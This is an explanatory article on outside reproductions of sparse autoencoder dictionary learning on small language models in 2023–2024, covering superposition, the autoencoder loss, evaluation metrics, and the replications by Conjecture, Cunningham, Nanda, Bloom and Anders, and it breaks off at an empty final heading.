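# Outside reproductions of sparse autoencoder dictionary learning on small language models, 2023–2024

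## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what did Anthropic report?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The method became widely known in October 2023, when the AI company Anthropic applied it to a very small language model and reported thousands of parts, many with a recognisable meaning, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or legal language. Researchers outside Anthropic, some of whom had begun before that report appeared, trained sparse autoencoders on other small models. Their results help to separate what the method does in general from what was specific to Anthropic's model and training recipe.

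### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The hidden units of the MLP are called neurons, and their values at a given token are the MLP activations.

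It is hard to study such a model by finding what text activates each neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit with one meaning monosemantic. An observer can learn little from a high value on a polysemantic neuron, since in this example either a citation or a Korean sentence could have caused it.

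The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is any property of the text that the model represents. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, which suggests a limit of n features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks represent more features than this by giving each one a direction that is spread over many neurons and only almost perpendicular to the others. The number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which leaves room for many more than n features. However, the overlap between directions causes interference, so when one feature is present, features with overlapping directions look slightly present too. If features are sparse, meaning that each occurs in only a small share of the text, overlapping ones seldom occur together and there is little interference.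 A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, can also filter out small amounts of interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

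If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes this inference but distinguishes the two ideas, and Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and assigns equal probability to three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions. Anthropic's team had tried to train models without superposition,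 found that their neurons stayed polysemantic, and turned to decomposing models that were already trained.

Whether large language models use superposition is still an open question. The 2022 evidence came from toy networks and synthetic data, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) still introduces superposition as something researchers theorise. If the theory is right, every activation vector is the sum of a few directions from a long fixed list. Finding that list, and the few entries in use at each token, is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. In general, 512 measurements are not enough to recover 4,000 unknown numbers, but they often are when nearly all of those numbers are zero.

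### The autoencoder and its loss

Let x be the vector of MLP activations at one token, with n entries. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer of m units, usually with m larger than n. These hidden units are its latents (many papers call them "features" as well, which blurs the difference between what the autoencoder finds and what the model represents). It computes the latents' activations f and then a reconstruction x̂:

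f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a bias b, which stands for the layer's typical activation, and multiplies the result by a matrix E with one row for each latent. It then adds a separate bias a for each latent and sets negative results to zero. Each row of E therefore works as a detector, with a negative entry in a as its threshold. The second line is the decoder. The columns of D are the dictionary, and each one is a direction in the space of neurons. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, sums the results, and adds b back.

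Training adjusts E, D, a and b to minimise, on average over many tokens,

(1/n) ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the summed size of the activations. Raising the coefficient λ makes the activations smaller but increases the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, a wide autoencoder could reconstruct x well using hundreds of latents at a time, none of which would have to be interpretable.

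A case with one latent shows how the L1 penalty works. Suppose x − b lies exactly along one dictionary direction and has length s, and take the squared error as a plain sum, without the factor 1/n. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 when s is below λ/2. The penalty therefore produces the sparsity the method needs by setting weak activations to exactly zero, but it also has the unwanted effect of shrinking strong activations by λ/2. Because of such side effects, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a different architecture in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

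Anyone repeating the work must keep the columns of D at length one. Otherwise training could halve every activation, double every column, and cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They must also decide whether the encoder and decoder share a matrix. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used the transpose of the encoder as the decoder. Bricken and colleagues kept the two matrices separate because they found that the encoder rows for similar latents then point away from each other, which keeps the latents from activating one another.

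The other detail is the factor 1/n, which appears because Anthropic averaged the squared error over the vector's entries but summed the L1 penalty. With 512 neurons, code that sums both terms needs a λ 512 times as large for the same trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, so copying a coefficient from one codebase to another can change that trade-off substantially.

### How researchers measure the result

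A low training loss does not show that the latents are interpretable. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show this but did not find one, so they used several partial measures and read examples manually.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A latent's activation density is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. The densities of all the latents add up to L0, so a dictionary of 4,000 latents with an L0 of 20 has an average density of 0.5%. A lower L0 makes each token's description shorter but usually makes the reconstruction worse. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns wrong features, and that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have an L0 that is too low.

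A dead latent is one that never activates on a large sample of text, so it takes up space in the dictionary without explaining anything. Ultra-low-density latents are nearly dead, firing far more rarely than the main group. Studies choose different cutoffs for them; Bricken and colleagues used one token in a million.

Researchers often compare two dictionaries using maximum cosine similarity (MCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For each direction in the first dictionary, researchers compute its similarity to every direction in the second and keep the highest value. The result depends on which dictionary comes first. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, which gives 768 values if the smaller dictionary comes first and 1,536 if the larger one does. Every latent in the smaller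 dictionary may have a close match in the larger one even if many latents in the larger one have no close match in the smaller. MCS also requires both dictionaries to describe the same neurons. Neuron 12 in one model has nothing to do with neuron 12 in a separately trained model, so researchers comparing dictionaries from two such models have to compare how the latents activate on the same text.

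The last measure asks how much of the model's behaviour the reconstruction keeps. The model's own loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers measure that loss three times: with the model intact, with the layer's activations set to zero, and with the autoencoder's output spliced in where the activations were. Then

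loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with autoencoder spliced in) / (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 3.50, zeroing the layer raises it to 4.10, and splicing in the autoencoder gives 3.62. The autoencoder avoids 0.48 of the 0.60 increase caused by zeroing the layer, so the loss recovered is 80%.

The percentage depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. In *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a Google DeepMind group reports an autoencoder on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL that raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Zeroing the residual stream pushes the loss above 10, so the autoencoder scores about 97.5%. The same increase of 0.18 would score 70% in an MLP layer like the invented one above, where zeroing adds only 0.60 to the loss. Percentages from different places in a model, or from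 different models, are therefore not directly comparable.

### Anthropic's experiment

Bricken and colleagues published their results on 4 October 2023. They used a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text corpus. This was a lot of text for such a small model, but they hoped overtraining would make its representations cleaner.

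A model of this size probably has fewer features to find, so small dictionaries might cover them. Its MLP also acts almost directly on the output. Apart from one rescaling step, each latent adds a fixed amount to the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Researchers can therefore read a latent's effect on the predictions directly from the weights. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this near-linear structure also has a drawback. It makes features in this model more likely to be directions, so it is less certain that the result extends to deeper models. They were reassured by Cunningham and colleagues' work on models with several layers.

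To train the autoencoders, the team ran the model over 40 million passages, kept the activation vectors at 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Training used just over 8 billion of these vectors without repeating any. Dictionary sizes ranged from 512 latents, one for each neuron, to 131,072, or 256 for each neuron. The team also trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed. Most of the close analysis concerns A/1, a run with 4,096 latents on the first transformer. A name such as A/1/3450 identifies latent 3450 of that run.

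### How interpretable were the latents?

The main evidence is a set of human ratings. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. People who see only the text that activates a unit most tend to find a meaning even in polysemantic neurons, because the neurons' other meanings appear at weaker activations. The team therefore sampled text from 11 equal intervals of each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit and rated each interval against it. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in the interpretation, its fit with the activating tokens, its fit with the tokens the unit made more likely, and its specificity.

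He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis at all. A gap that wide is hard to explain by chance or generous scoring. However, the sample was small, and he was the only rater and a member of the team, so we don't know whether a second person would agree. The analysis also left out the 460 latents that were dead or ultra-low-density, about 11% of the dictionary, so the score describes only the remaining latents. Weaker activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that some dictionary directions may differ slightly from the correct ones.

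To cover more latents than a person could, the team had Anthropic's language model Claude explain each one from sample text. In a fresh session, Claude then used only the explanation to predict the latent's activations on new text. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, and latents also scored well above neurons on this measure. In a related test, Claude used the same explanation to judge whether the latent makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons; guessing would give 50%.

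### The Arabic-script latent

The paper's most thorough case study is of A/1/3450, a latent that responds to text in Arabic script. A program can recognise Arabic script from its character codes, so the researchers did not have to rely on their own reading to identify it. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, more than 600 times its 0.13% share of the training tokens. The proportion rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

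The latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another latent, A/1/3134, fires instead. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the program's Arabic score was 0.74. Calling it "the Arabic latent" is therefore a slight overstatement, since several latents respond to Arabic.

The autoencoder is trained on the model's activations, not on what the model does with them, so a latent could track Arabic text without the model using it. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested the latent's effects on the output. Judging by its weights, the latent raises the probability of Arabic characters and of the byte tokens that begin them. When they removed its contribution, the model's predictions on Arabic text got worse. When they fixed it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text consistent with the Arabic interpretation.

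No single neuron matches this latent, so anyone studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed it. Among the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, Arabic appears only once. The neuron that correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative.

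Bricken and colleagues say they picked this latent, and three others they studied in the same way (for DNA, Hebrew, and base64, which encodes data as letters and digits), because they were easy to test. The case shows that the method can find a direction with one meaning and a matching effect. We need the ratings to judge how common such latents are.

### How much of the layer did the dictionary explain?

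Run A/1 recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest run, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. The team advised taking both figures with "a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would need more latents than the last. They also consider zeroing the layer an especially bad baseline, which makes any replacement look better. In informal tests with unpublished data, they reached similar percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. A high score therefore shows that the dictionary kept most of what the layer contributes to prediction, but it is not evidence that the dictionary found the right parts.

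### What an outsider could test

In its online summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic wrote that the main obstacle to interpreting large language models was now "engineering rather than science". This conclusion rests on several separate claims, and a reproduction can confirm one but not another.

- Most working latents are interpretable, and far more so than neurons. Testing this takes a trained dictionary and either human raters or a language model to do the scoring, preferably on latents chosen at random.
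- The dictionary recovers most of the layer's contribution to prediction. This is the easiest claim to put a number on, but the number means little without the L0, the dictionary size and the loss with the layer zeroed.
- Few latents die. In A/1 only 168 of 4,096 were fully dead, with the help of resampling, which resets dead latents during training. The claim holds for modest dictionaries at best: Templeton, Batson and Henighan, in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, recall that in Anthropic's very wide autoencoders most latents ended up in the ultra-low-density group.
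- Larger dictionaries split features. Where a small dictionary has one latent for base64 text, a larger one has several narrower ones. A tester needs at least two dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer.
- Similar latents appear in separately trained models. Anthropic compared two transformers with the same design and the same training text, which is the mildest version of this test. A different architecture, or different training data, would make it harder to pass.

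## Who else tried the method, and how independent were they?

Outside work on sparse autoencoders for language models began in December 2022, ten months before Anthropic's paper. Elhage and colleagues had suggested dictionary learning as one way to undo superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up the idea and posted early results in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

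### A test with known answers

They started with synthetic data, because nobody knows a real model's true features. They drew random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and treated these as the true features. To make each data point, they switched on a few features, gave each a random strength and added them up. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, as one would expect in text. The autoencoder received only the sums. If the method worked, the columns of its decoder would match the true features.

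They scored each dictionary by finding every true feature's maximum cosine similarity to any dictionary entry, then averaging across features. With a suitable L1 penalty, the autoencoder recovered almost all the true features. This slightly surprised them, since they had thought it might learn other directions that also reconstructed the data well. It did so when the penalty was too weak, so low reconstruction error alone didn't show that the method had succeeded. The method worked across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with up to eight times as many latents as true features.

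They then trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations of a real model, a six-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream that they had trained on Wikipedia. (Bricken and colleagues mistakenly say it has one layer.) They had no list of true features to check against, so they looked for signs that had accompanied success in the invented data. These included latents beginning to die once the dictionary was larger than necessary, and dictionaries of different sizes agreeing with each other. They reasoned that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, since only one dictionary is correct and two of the many incorrect ones would be unlikely to match.

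The team could not tell whether it had found the model's features, because no latents died even in the largest dictionaries and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. It reported "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features. In a later retrospective, Sharkey regretted publishing that figure because many readers took it too seriously, and wrote that the autoencoders had probably not been trained for long enough.

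### A much smaller model

In April 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again with a tiny model in *Minor sparse coding update*. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions, and they trained the autoencoders on the 64 neurons of its third layer. They also made the invented data harder by using eight features per dimension. The results from the model now looked much more like those from the invented data. Very tentatively, they estimated that the layer held between 512 and 1,024 features and that a person could easily label roughly 600 of them, more than nine per neuron. One latent, for example, fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

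The researchers extrapolated the figure of 600 from a subset that they labelled themselves. Their slides list a random sample of 31 latents, of which they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so and one as possibly dead. Some of the other labels join things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". The researchers did not compare latents with neurons, which they left as a next step. The update therefore made the method look promising on a real model, but it did not show that latents were easier to interpret than neurons.

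### The first replications

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith, who later co-wrote the Pythia paper, were the first to publish replications of this work. On 2 June 2023 they announced that they had reproduced the experiment on synthetic data. They released their code, which mattered because Conjecture's was proprietary.

Two weeks later they reported the same kind of experiment on a real model, a transformer they had trained themselves with six layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP. It was a poor language model. Its loss of 5.13 is equivalent to choosing among about 170 equally likely next tokens.

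Cunningham and Riggs Smith trained dictionaries of several sizes on the second layer's MLP activations. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, they computed the maximum cosine similarity (MCS) with any latent in a larger one. The scores had one peak close to 1 and another between about 0.25 and 0.4. Random vectors would produce the lower peak, as a simulation by their collaborator Robert Huben confirmed. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in magnitude, but the best match among 4,096 random directions is about 0.3.

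Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical partner in larger dictionaries. In a dictionary of 2,048, most had no partner in the dictionary of 4,096, and many of those without one never activated. The dictionary of 2,048 still had more matched latents than the dictionary of 512. An average similarity score over all latents would have hidden this increase, because unmatched latents lower the average. Huben's *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023) speculated that the high-scoring latents are the real features and the low-scoring ones are dead or artefacts of noise.

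Cunningham and Riggs Smith considered the experiment a success because it produced many more matched latents than the layer had neurons. The strongest examples for these latents also usually looked interpretable, but the pair said they could claim nothing significant until they had compared the latents with neurons and with other ways of choosing directions.

Two dictionaries may agree on a feature that isn't real, because they learn from the same activations with the same loss and may both learn an artefact which that loss favours. In the synthetic data, features the dictionaries agreed on did tend to be correct, but Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had built that data from a fixed list of directions. The method is partly meant to find out whether a language model has such a list. In their Conjecture report, they suggested that it might not, and that a real feature might be better described by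 a spread of directions than by a single one.

The replication also corrected a mistake in Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's code, which divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. Because of this, they had found that larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients, which made it hard to search for good settings. Going from 512 latents to 4,096, for example, made the penalty on each activation eight times smaller, so the coefficient had to be eight times larger to compensate. After Cunningham and Riggs Smith removed the division, one coefficient worked across a wide range of dictionary sizes.

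### Parallel discovery and deliberate replication

The same group then moved to larger models. Bricken and colleagues recount that Riggs Smith found latents that looked interpretable in an MLP layer of another six-layer model, including one for dollar signs in LaTeX equations, and then extended the work to the model's residual stream. Cunningham added automated interpretability scores in July. The work led to the Pythia paper, which Cunningham and colleagues released in September 2023. It covers Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both from a public model family, and deals mainly with the residual stream.

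Anthropic's paper came out on 4 October, after the Pythia paper, so the Pythia paper cannot be a reproduction of it. Sharkey, who supervised the Pythia project, calls the two "parallel works". They also differed in ways that a replicator would have avoided. Cunningham and colleagues trained on between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, whereas Anthropic used 8 billion, and Cunningham's group did not resample dead latents. Because of these differences, the agreement between the two papers is stronger evidence that interpretable latents don't depend on one particular training setup.

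Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, made the first deliberate replication of the company's paper. He trained an autoencoder on the MLP activations of gelu-1l, a public one-layer model, using eight latents for each neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's run A/1. He reported in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) that the core results seemed to hold. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, and described them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

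| Date | Authors | Model | Part of the model | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture | Invented data; own six-layer transformer (256-dimensional residual stream) | MLP activations | Early proposal and test |
| April 2023 | Sharkey and colleagues | Own six-layer transformer (16-dimensional) | MLP activations | Follow-up by the same team |
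| June 2023 | Cunningham and Riggs Smith | Invented data; own six-layer transformer (32-dimensional) | MLP activations | Replication of Sharkey and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly residual stream | Parallel discovery; another part of a model |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic's one-layer transformer | MLP activations | The result under test |
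| Late 2023 | Nanda | gelu-1l, a one-layer transformer | MLP activations | Deliberate replication; same design, new model |
| February 2024 | Bloom | GPT-2 small | Residual stream at every layer | Same method on another part of a model |

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nanda ran the most direct test by repeating Anthropic's design on a new model. If his latents had been no easier to interpret than neurons, the obvious conclusion would have been that Anthropic's result depended on its own model or on details of its training.

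Cunningham and Bloom tested whether the method is useful beyond one-layer MLPs by applying it to the residual stream. A failure there would be weak evidence against Anthropic's result, because the residual stream differs from MLP activations in ways that could matter. For example, its values can be negative or positive, whereas the neuron activations in Anthropic's model are never negative.

A third option is to study a dictionary that someone else has trained. Nanda and Bloom made this possible by releasing their autoencoders. One reader of Nanda's post loaded his dictionary and compared the directions of latents that fire on more than one token in 10,000. Their cosine similarities had a variance of 0.002, four times what random directions in 2,048 dimensions would give, so the directions overlap more than chance predicts. Such a check requires no training and can reveal mistakes in how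 the original researcher measured the dictionary. However, it cannot show whether a new training run would produce a similar dictionary, because everyone who studies Nanda's autoencoder is studying the same training run.

Public code also lets outsiders check for errors. Within a day of Bloom's release, someone spotted an error in his code for reviving dead latents. Bloom ran further experiments and revised his explanation of why so few latents had died.

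### How independent were the groups?

The groups did not choose the method independently. Cunningham and colleagues write that work by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge motivated theirs, and Sharkey is one of their co-authors. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, commented on Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's report for Conjecture before its release, and by June 2023 he had replicated its experiment on synthetic data. In their paper, Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches.

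This shared origin limits what their agreement can show. They all trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, so any distortion from this design should appear in all their results. One example is the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, which Sharkey also points out in his retrospective. More replications with the same loss would not remove that bias, even on other models.

The groups also read each other's work before publication. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, who rated the latents for Anthropic, for feedback on drafts. Anthropic's researchers thank Nanda and four of the Pythia paper's five authors. They invited comments from several outside researchers with whom they had discussed preliminary results, and they printed a summary of Nanda's replication with their paper. They had also advised him to avoid putting many tokens from the same passage into one training batch.

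Nanda used a different model, different training text and his own code. As an invited commentator, he may have been inclined to look for agreement, but his close contact with Anthropic does not seem to have kept unfavorable results from being published. Along with the successes, he reported a serious problem, which was that more than half of his latents hardly ever fired. Templeton, Batson and Henighan, researchers at Anthropic, took up his observations about these latents in a later research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work.

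Using Anthropic's training advice makes some results less independent than others. Bloom took two of his main techniques from Anthropic: ghost gradients, an extra training signal for dead latents, and a particular starting value for the decoder bias. His low count of dead latents in most layers is therefore partly a test of that advice, and it doesn't show how well someone would have done without it. The advice gives much less reason to doubt a latent that responds to mentions of presidents, because it doesn't specify what any latent should respond to.

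Bloom's study also had ties to the other outside work. Nanda was one of his two mentors, and the other, Arthur Conmy, had discussed experiments with Cunningham's team. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supported both Cunningham's and Bloom's research.

Some of these outsiders later joined Anthropic's work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applies sparse autoencoders to the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, lists both Cunningham and Callum McDougall as authors. Bloom had used McDougall's version of Anthropic's feature displays to inspect his own latents. Cunningham's later involvement does not make his 2023 Pythia results less independent of Anthropic, but the 2024 paper should not count as confirmation of them by an unconnected team.

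## Did the result hold in another one-layer model?

Two outsiders repeated Anthropic's experiment on other one-layer models, and both found many interpretable latents. Neither rated enough latents to check Anthropic's scores, and neither compared latents with neurons. There is therefore good outside evidence that interpretable latents exist, but much less that most latents are interpretable.

### Nanda's design

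Nanda's replication used gelu-1l, a model anyone can load through the interpretability library TransformerLens. It has a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 neurons, and it was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web pages and 20% from Python code. Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the MLP activations, using 2 billion tokens and an L1 coefficient of 0.003. Training took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. His first few attempts failed because the L1 penalty was too high, which left almost all the latents dead.

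He lacked the storage to save and shuffle all 2 billion activation vectors in advance, as Anthropic had done with its own, so he kept a buffer of activations from 1.5 million passages of 128 tokens each. He shuffled the buffer, drew training batches from it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. This mostly kept tokens from the same passage out of the same batch, but they still landed in nearby batches, which he thought might do some harm.

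Several other parts of the design differ from Anthropic's. The model's neurons use the GELU activation function, a smooth variant of ReLU that outputs small negative values for some inputs where ReLU would output zero. The training text is different, and the layer has four times as many neurons. Nanda trained a dictionary four times as large on a quarter as many activation vectors, or about 122,000 per latent, compared with 2 million in Anthropic's run A/1. Bricken and colleagues had found that more data made latents sharper and easier to interpret, so having less data should have made good results harder to get.

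The two also resampled latents differently. Anthropic looked for dead latents at four points in training and reset each one to match an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda gave new random weights to any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Nanda's method was easier to program, but Anthropic reported that random resets worked less well than its own method. Nanda pointed out that his cutoff also prevented the autoencoder from learning features that rare.

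Nanda's study differs from Anthropic's in so many ways that it is only a loose replication. A strict replication would use the same model and text, and would mainly reveal mistakes in Anthropic's code or measurements. A good result in Nanda's version shows that the method can work without ReLU neurons, the Pile or Anthropic's resampling procedure.

### How good was the dictionary?

Nanda's autoencoder recovered 92% of the loss, compared with 79% for A/1. This doesn't show that Nanda's dictionary is better, because Nanda did not report the L0 or the loss with the layer zeroed.

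About 60% of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret the ones he looked at. Removing all the rare latents lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%, so nearly all the reconstruction came from the other 40%, or roughly 6,500 latents.

He looked at the first eight of these ordinary latents and judged six to be interpretable. One responds to headlines and other text in title case. It raises the probability of tokens that start with a capital letter or continue a word, which are what usually come next in a headline. Another fires on a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", and raises the probability of "'ll". Others fire on the word "though", on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, or on the token after "de", "se" or "le".

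Of these, latents that respond to a single token are the weakest evidence that the autoencoder found something the model had computed, because a one-layer model receives the current token directly as input. The "and I" latent and the one for tokens after "de" are better evidence because they also depend on the previous token, and information about that token can reach the MLP only through attention.

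Eight latents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. With six out of eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. Taking the first eight probably did not bias the sample, since the numbering of latents is arbitrary. But Nanda was the only judge, he knew he was looking at latents, and he did not rate any neurons for comparison. He called the evidence anecdotal and wrote that he had not studied the question rigorously.

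The sample still gives a rough idea of how many latents are interpretable. If only 35% of the 6,500 ordinary latents were, that would be about 2,300, more than the number of neurons in the layer. Some could be narrow variants of the same feature, so there may be fewer distinct features.

### Are the latents just neurons?

Anthropic had shown in a few case studies that a latent can be spread over many neurons. Nanda measured this spread for all of his ordinary latents. Each latent's decoder direction has one weight for each of the 2,048 neurons. He squared the weights and calculated the share of the total that came from the largest one and the share that came from the next nine. For example, if a direction of length one has a weight of 0.8 on a neuron, that neuron accounts for 64% of the total.

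He then sorted the latents into three groups:

- About 92% were dense, meaning that their ten largest weights together made up less than 35% of the total.
- About 4% depended mainly on one neuron, which supplied more than 35% while the next nine supplied less than 10%.
- The remaining 4% depended mainly on a handful of neurons.

The result surprised Nanda because only a few neurons are strongly active on any given token, so he had expected it to be useful for the autoencoder to learn single neurons or small groups of them. The result also matters for explaining how the layer works. Nanda could picture a neuron, or a small group of them, adding up evidence for a feature and firing once there is enough. He wrote that he had no idea how to reason that way about a feature spread over hundreds of neurons.

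A latent can count as dense under Nanda's cutoff even if its weights are not spread evenly or at random. Its ten largest weights could make up 30% of the total, compared with about 5% for a random direction in 2,048 dimensions.

He tested for this unevenness with kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. On his scale, numbers drawn from a normal distribution score zero. If the neurons were no more important than any other set of axes, each latent's weights should also score about zero. Almost all the latents scored higher, and the highest reached 1,700. A direction lying exactly along one neuron would score a little over 2,000. The neurons therefore matter to how the layer represents features, even though few features correspond to a single neuron.

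Some of the spread may have no effect on the model. The MLP multiplies its 2,048 neuron values by a matrix that produces 512 numbers, so three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neurons cannot influence the output. This is also true of Anthropic's model, which has the same proportions. Nanda found that a significant part of each latent's weights lay in those dimensions. The autoencoder learns them anyway because it is trained to reconstruct the whole activation vector. Nanda suggested training on the MLP's output instead, which would also make the autoencoder four times smaller, but he had the idea only after finishing his runs.

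He also could not rule out that the autoencoder had added noise to directions that really involve fewer neurons, and he did not check whether dense latents were harder to interpret.

### The same analysis on children's stories

In January 2024 Evan Anders repeated the analysis of neurons on a two-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple, artificially generated children's stories. He used an autoencoder trained by Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke, which has 32,768 latents and takes its input from the second layer's MLP. About 30 latents were active on each token. On a few stories, splicing in the reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 25%, while zeroing the layer raised it by 115%, so the loss recovered was roughly 78%.

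Anders plotted the same two shares for each latent, and the result was very similar to Nanda's, again with high kurtosis. The finding that most latents are spread over many neurons therefore holds in a second model with different training text. He also found that the only latents concentrated mainly on one or a few neurons were fairly common ones, active on more than one token in 1,000.

Next Anders counted how many latents had their largest weight on each neuron. The count was small for most neurons, but it was 475 for neuron 703. He read the strongest examples for about 150 of these latents, 100 chosen for their large activations and 50 because they pointed most strongly along neuron 703. The first group, whose directions depended little on neuron 703, was easy to label. It included latents for "Once upon a time", for the moral of a story and for moments that call for an exclamation mark.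 The second group was harder to interpret.

This is a first answer to the question Nanda left open, and suggests that latents don't need to resemble neurons to be interpretable. But the evidence is thin, because it covers one unusual neuron and one person's labels, and the two groups also differed in how strongly their latents fired.

A mistake by Anders shows why such labels call for caution. For a while he fed activations from the first layer into the autoencoder, which had been trained on the second. The strongest examples for a latent sometimes still looked interpretable. For instance, they might all fall on the same token in similar contexts. Anders wondered whether the two layers might store features in similar directions. He may also have been seeing patterns in the top examples that weaker ones would not have supported. Anthropic rated weaker activations as well because of this risk.

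### A mistake in the decoder lengths

Nanda reported that a bug in his training code kept the decoder directions from staying at length one. At each step, the code removed the part of the update parallel to each direction, which would have directly lengthened or shortened it. But the remaining perpendicular part still made the vector slightly longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides. The code never reset the lengths, so these small increases added up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

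The mistake is easy to make when following Anthropic's instructions. Bricken and colleagues say they first reset the lengths after every step, and that removing part of the update "instead" gave a lower loss. A reader could take this to mean the reset was no longer necessary.

Nanda warned that the bug might have affected his other results. It would most directly have affected the L1 penalty, which is smaller for latents with longer decoder directions. Some latents may therefore have fired more often than they would have under a uniform penalty, which could also have changed the loss recovered.

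Uneven lengths are less of a problem for the neuron analysis, because doubling every weight in a direction doesn't change each weight's share of the total or the kurtosis. There is also no obvious way for uneven lengths to make a meaningless latent appear to respond to headlines.

### A reproduction from scratch

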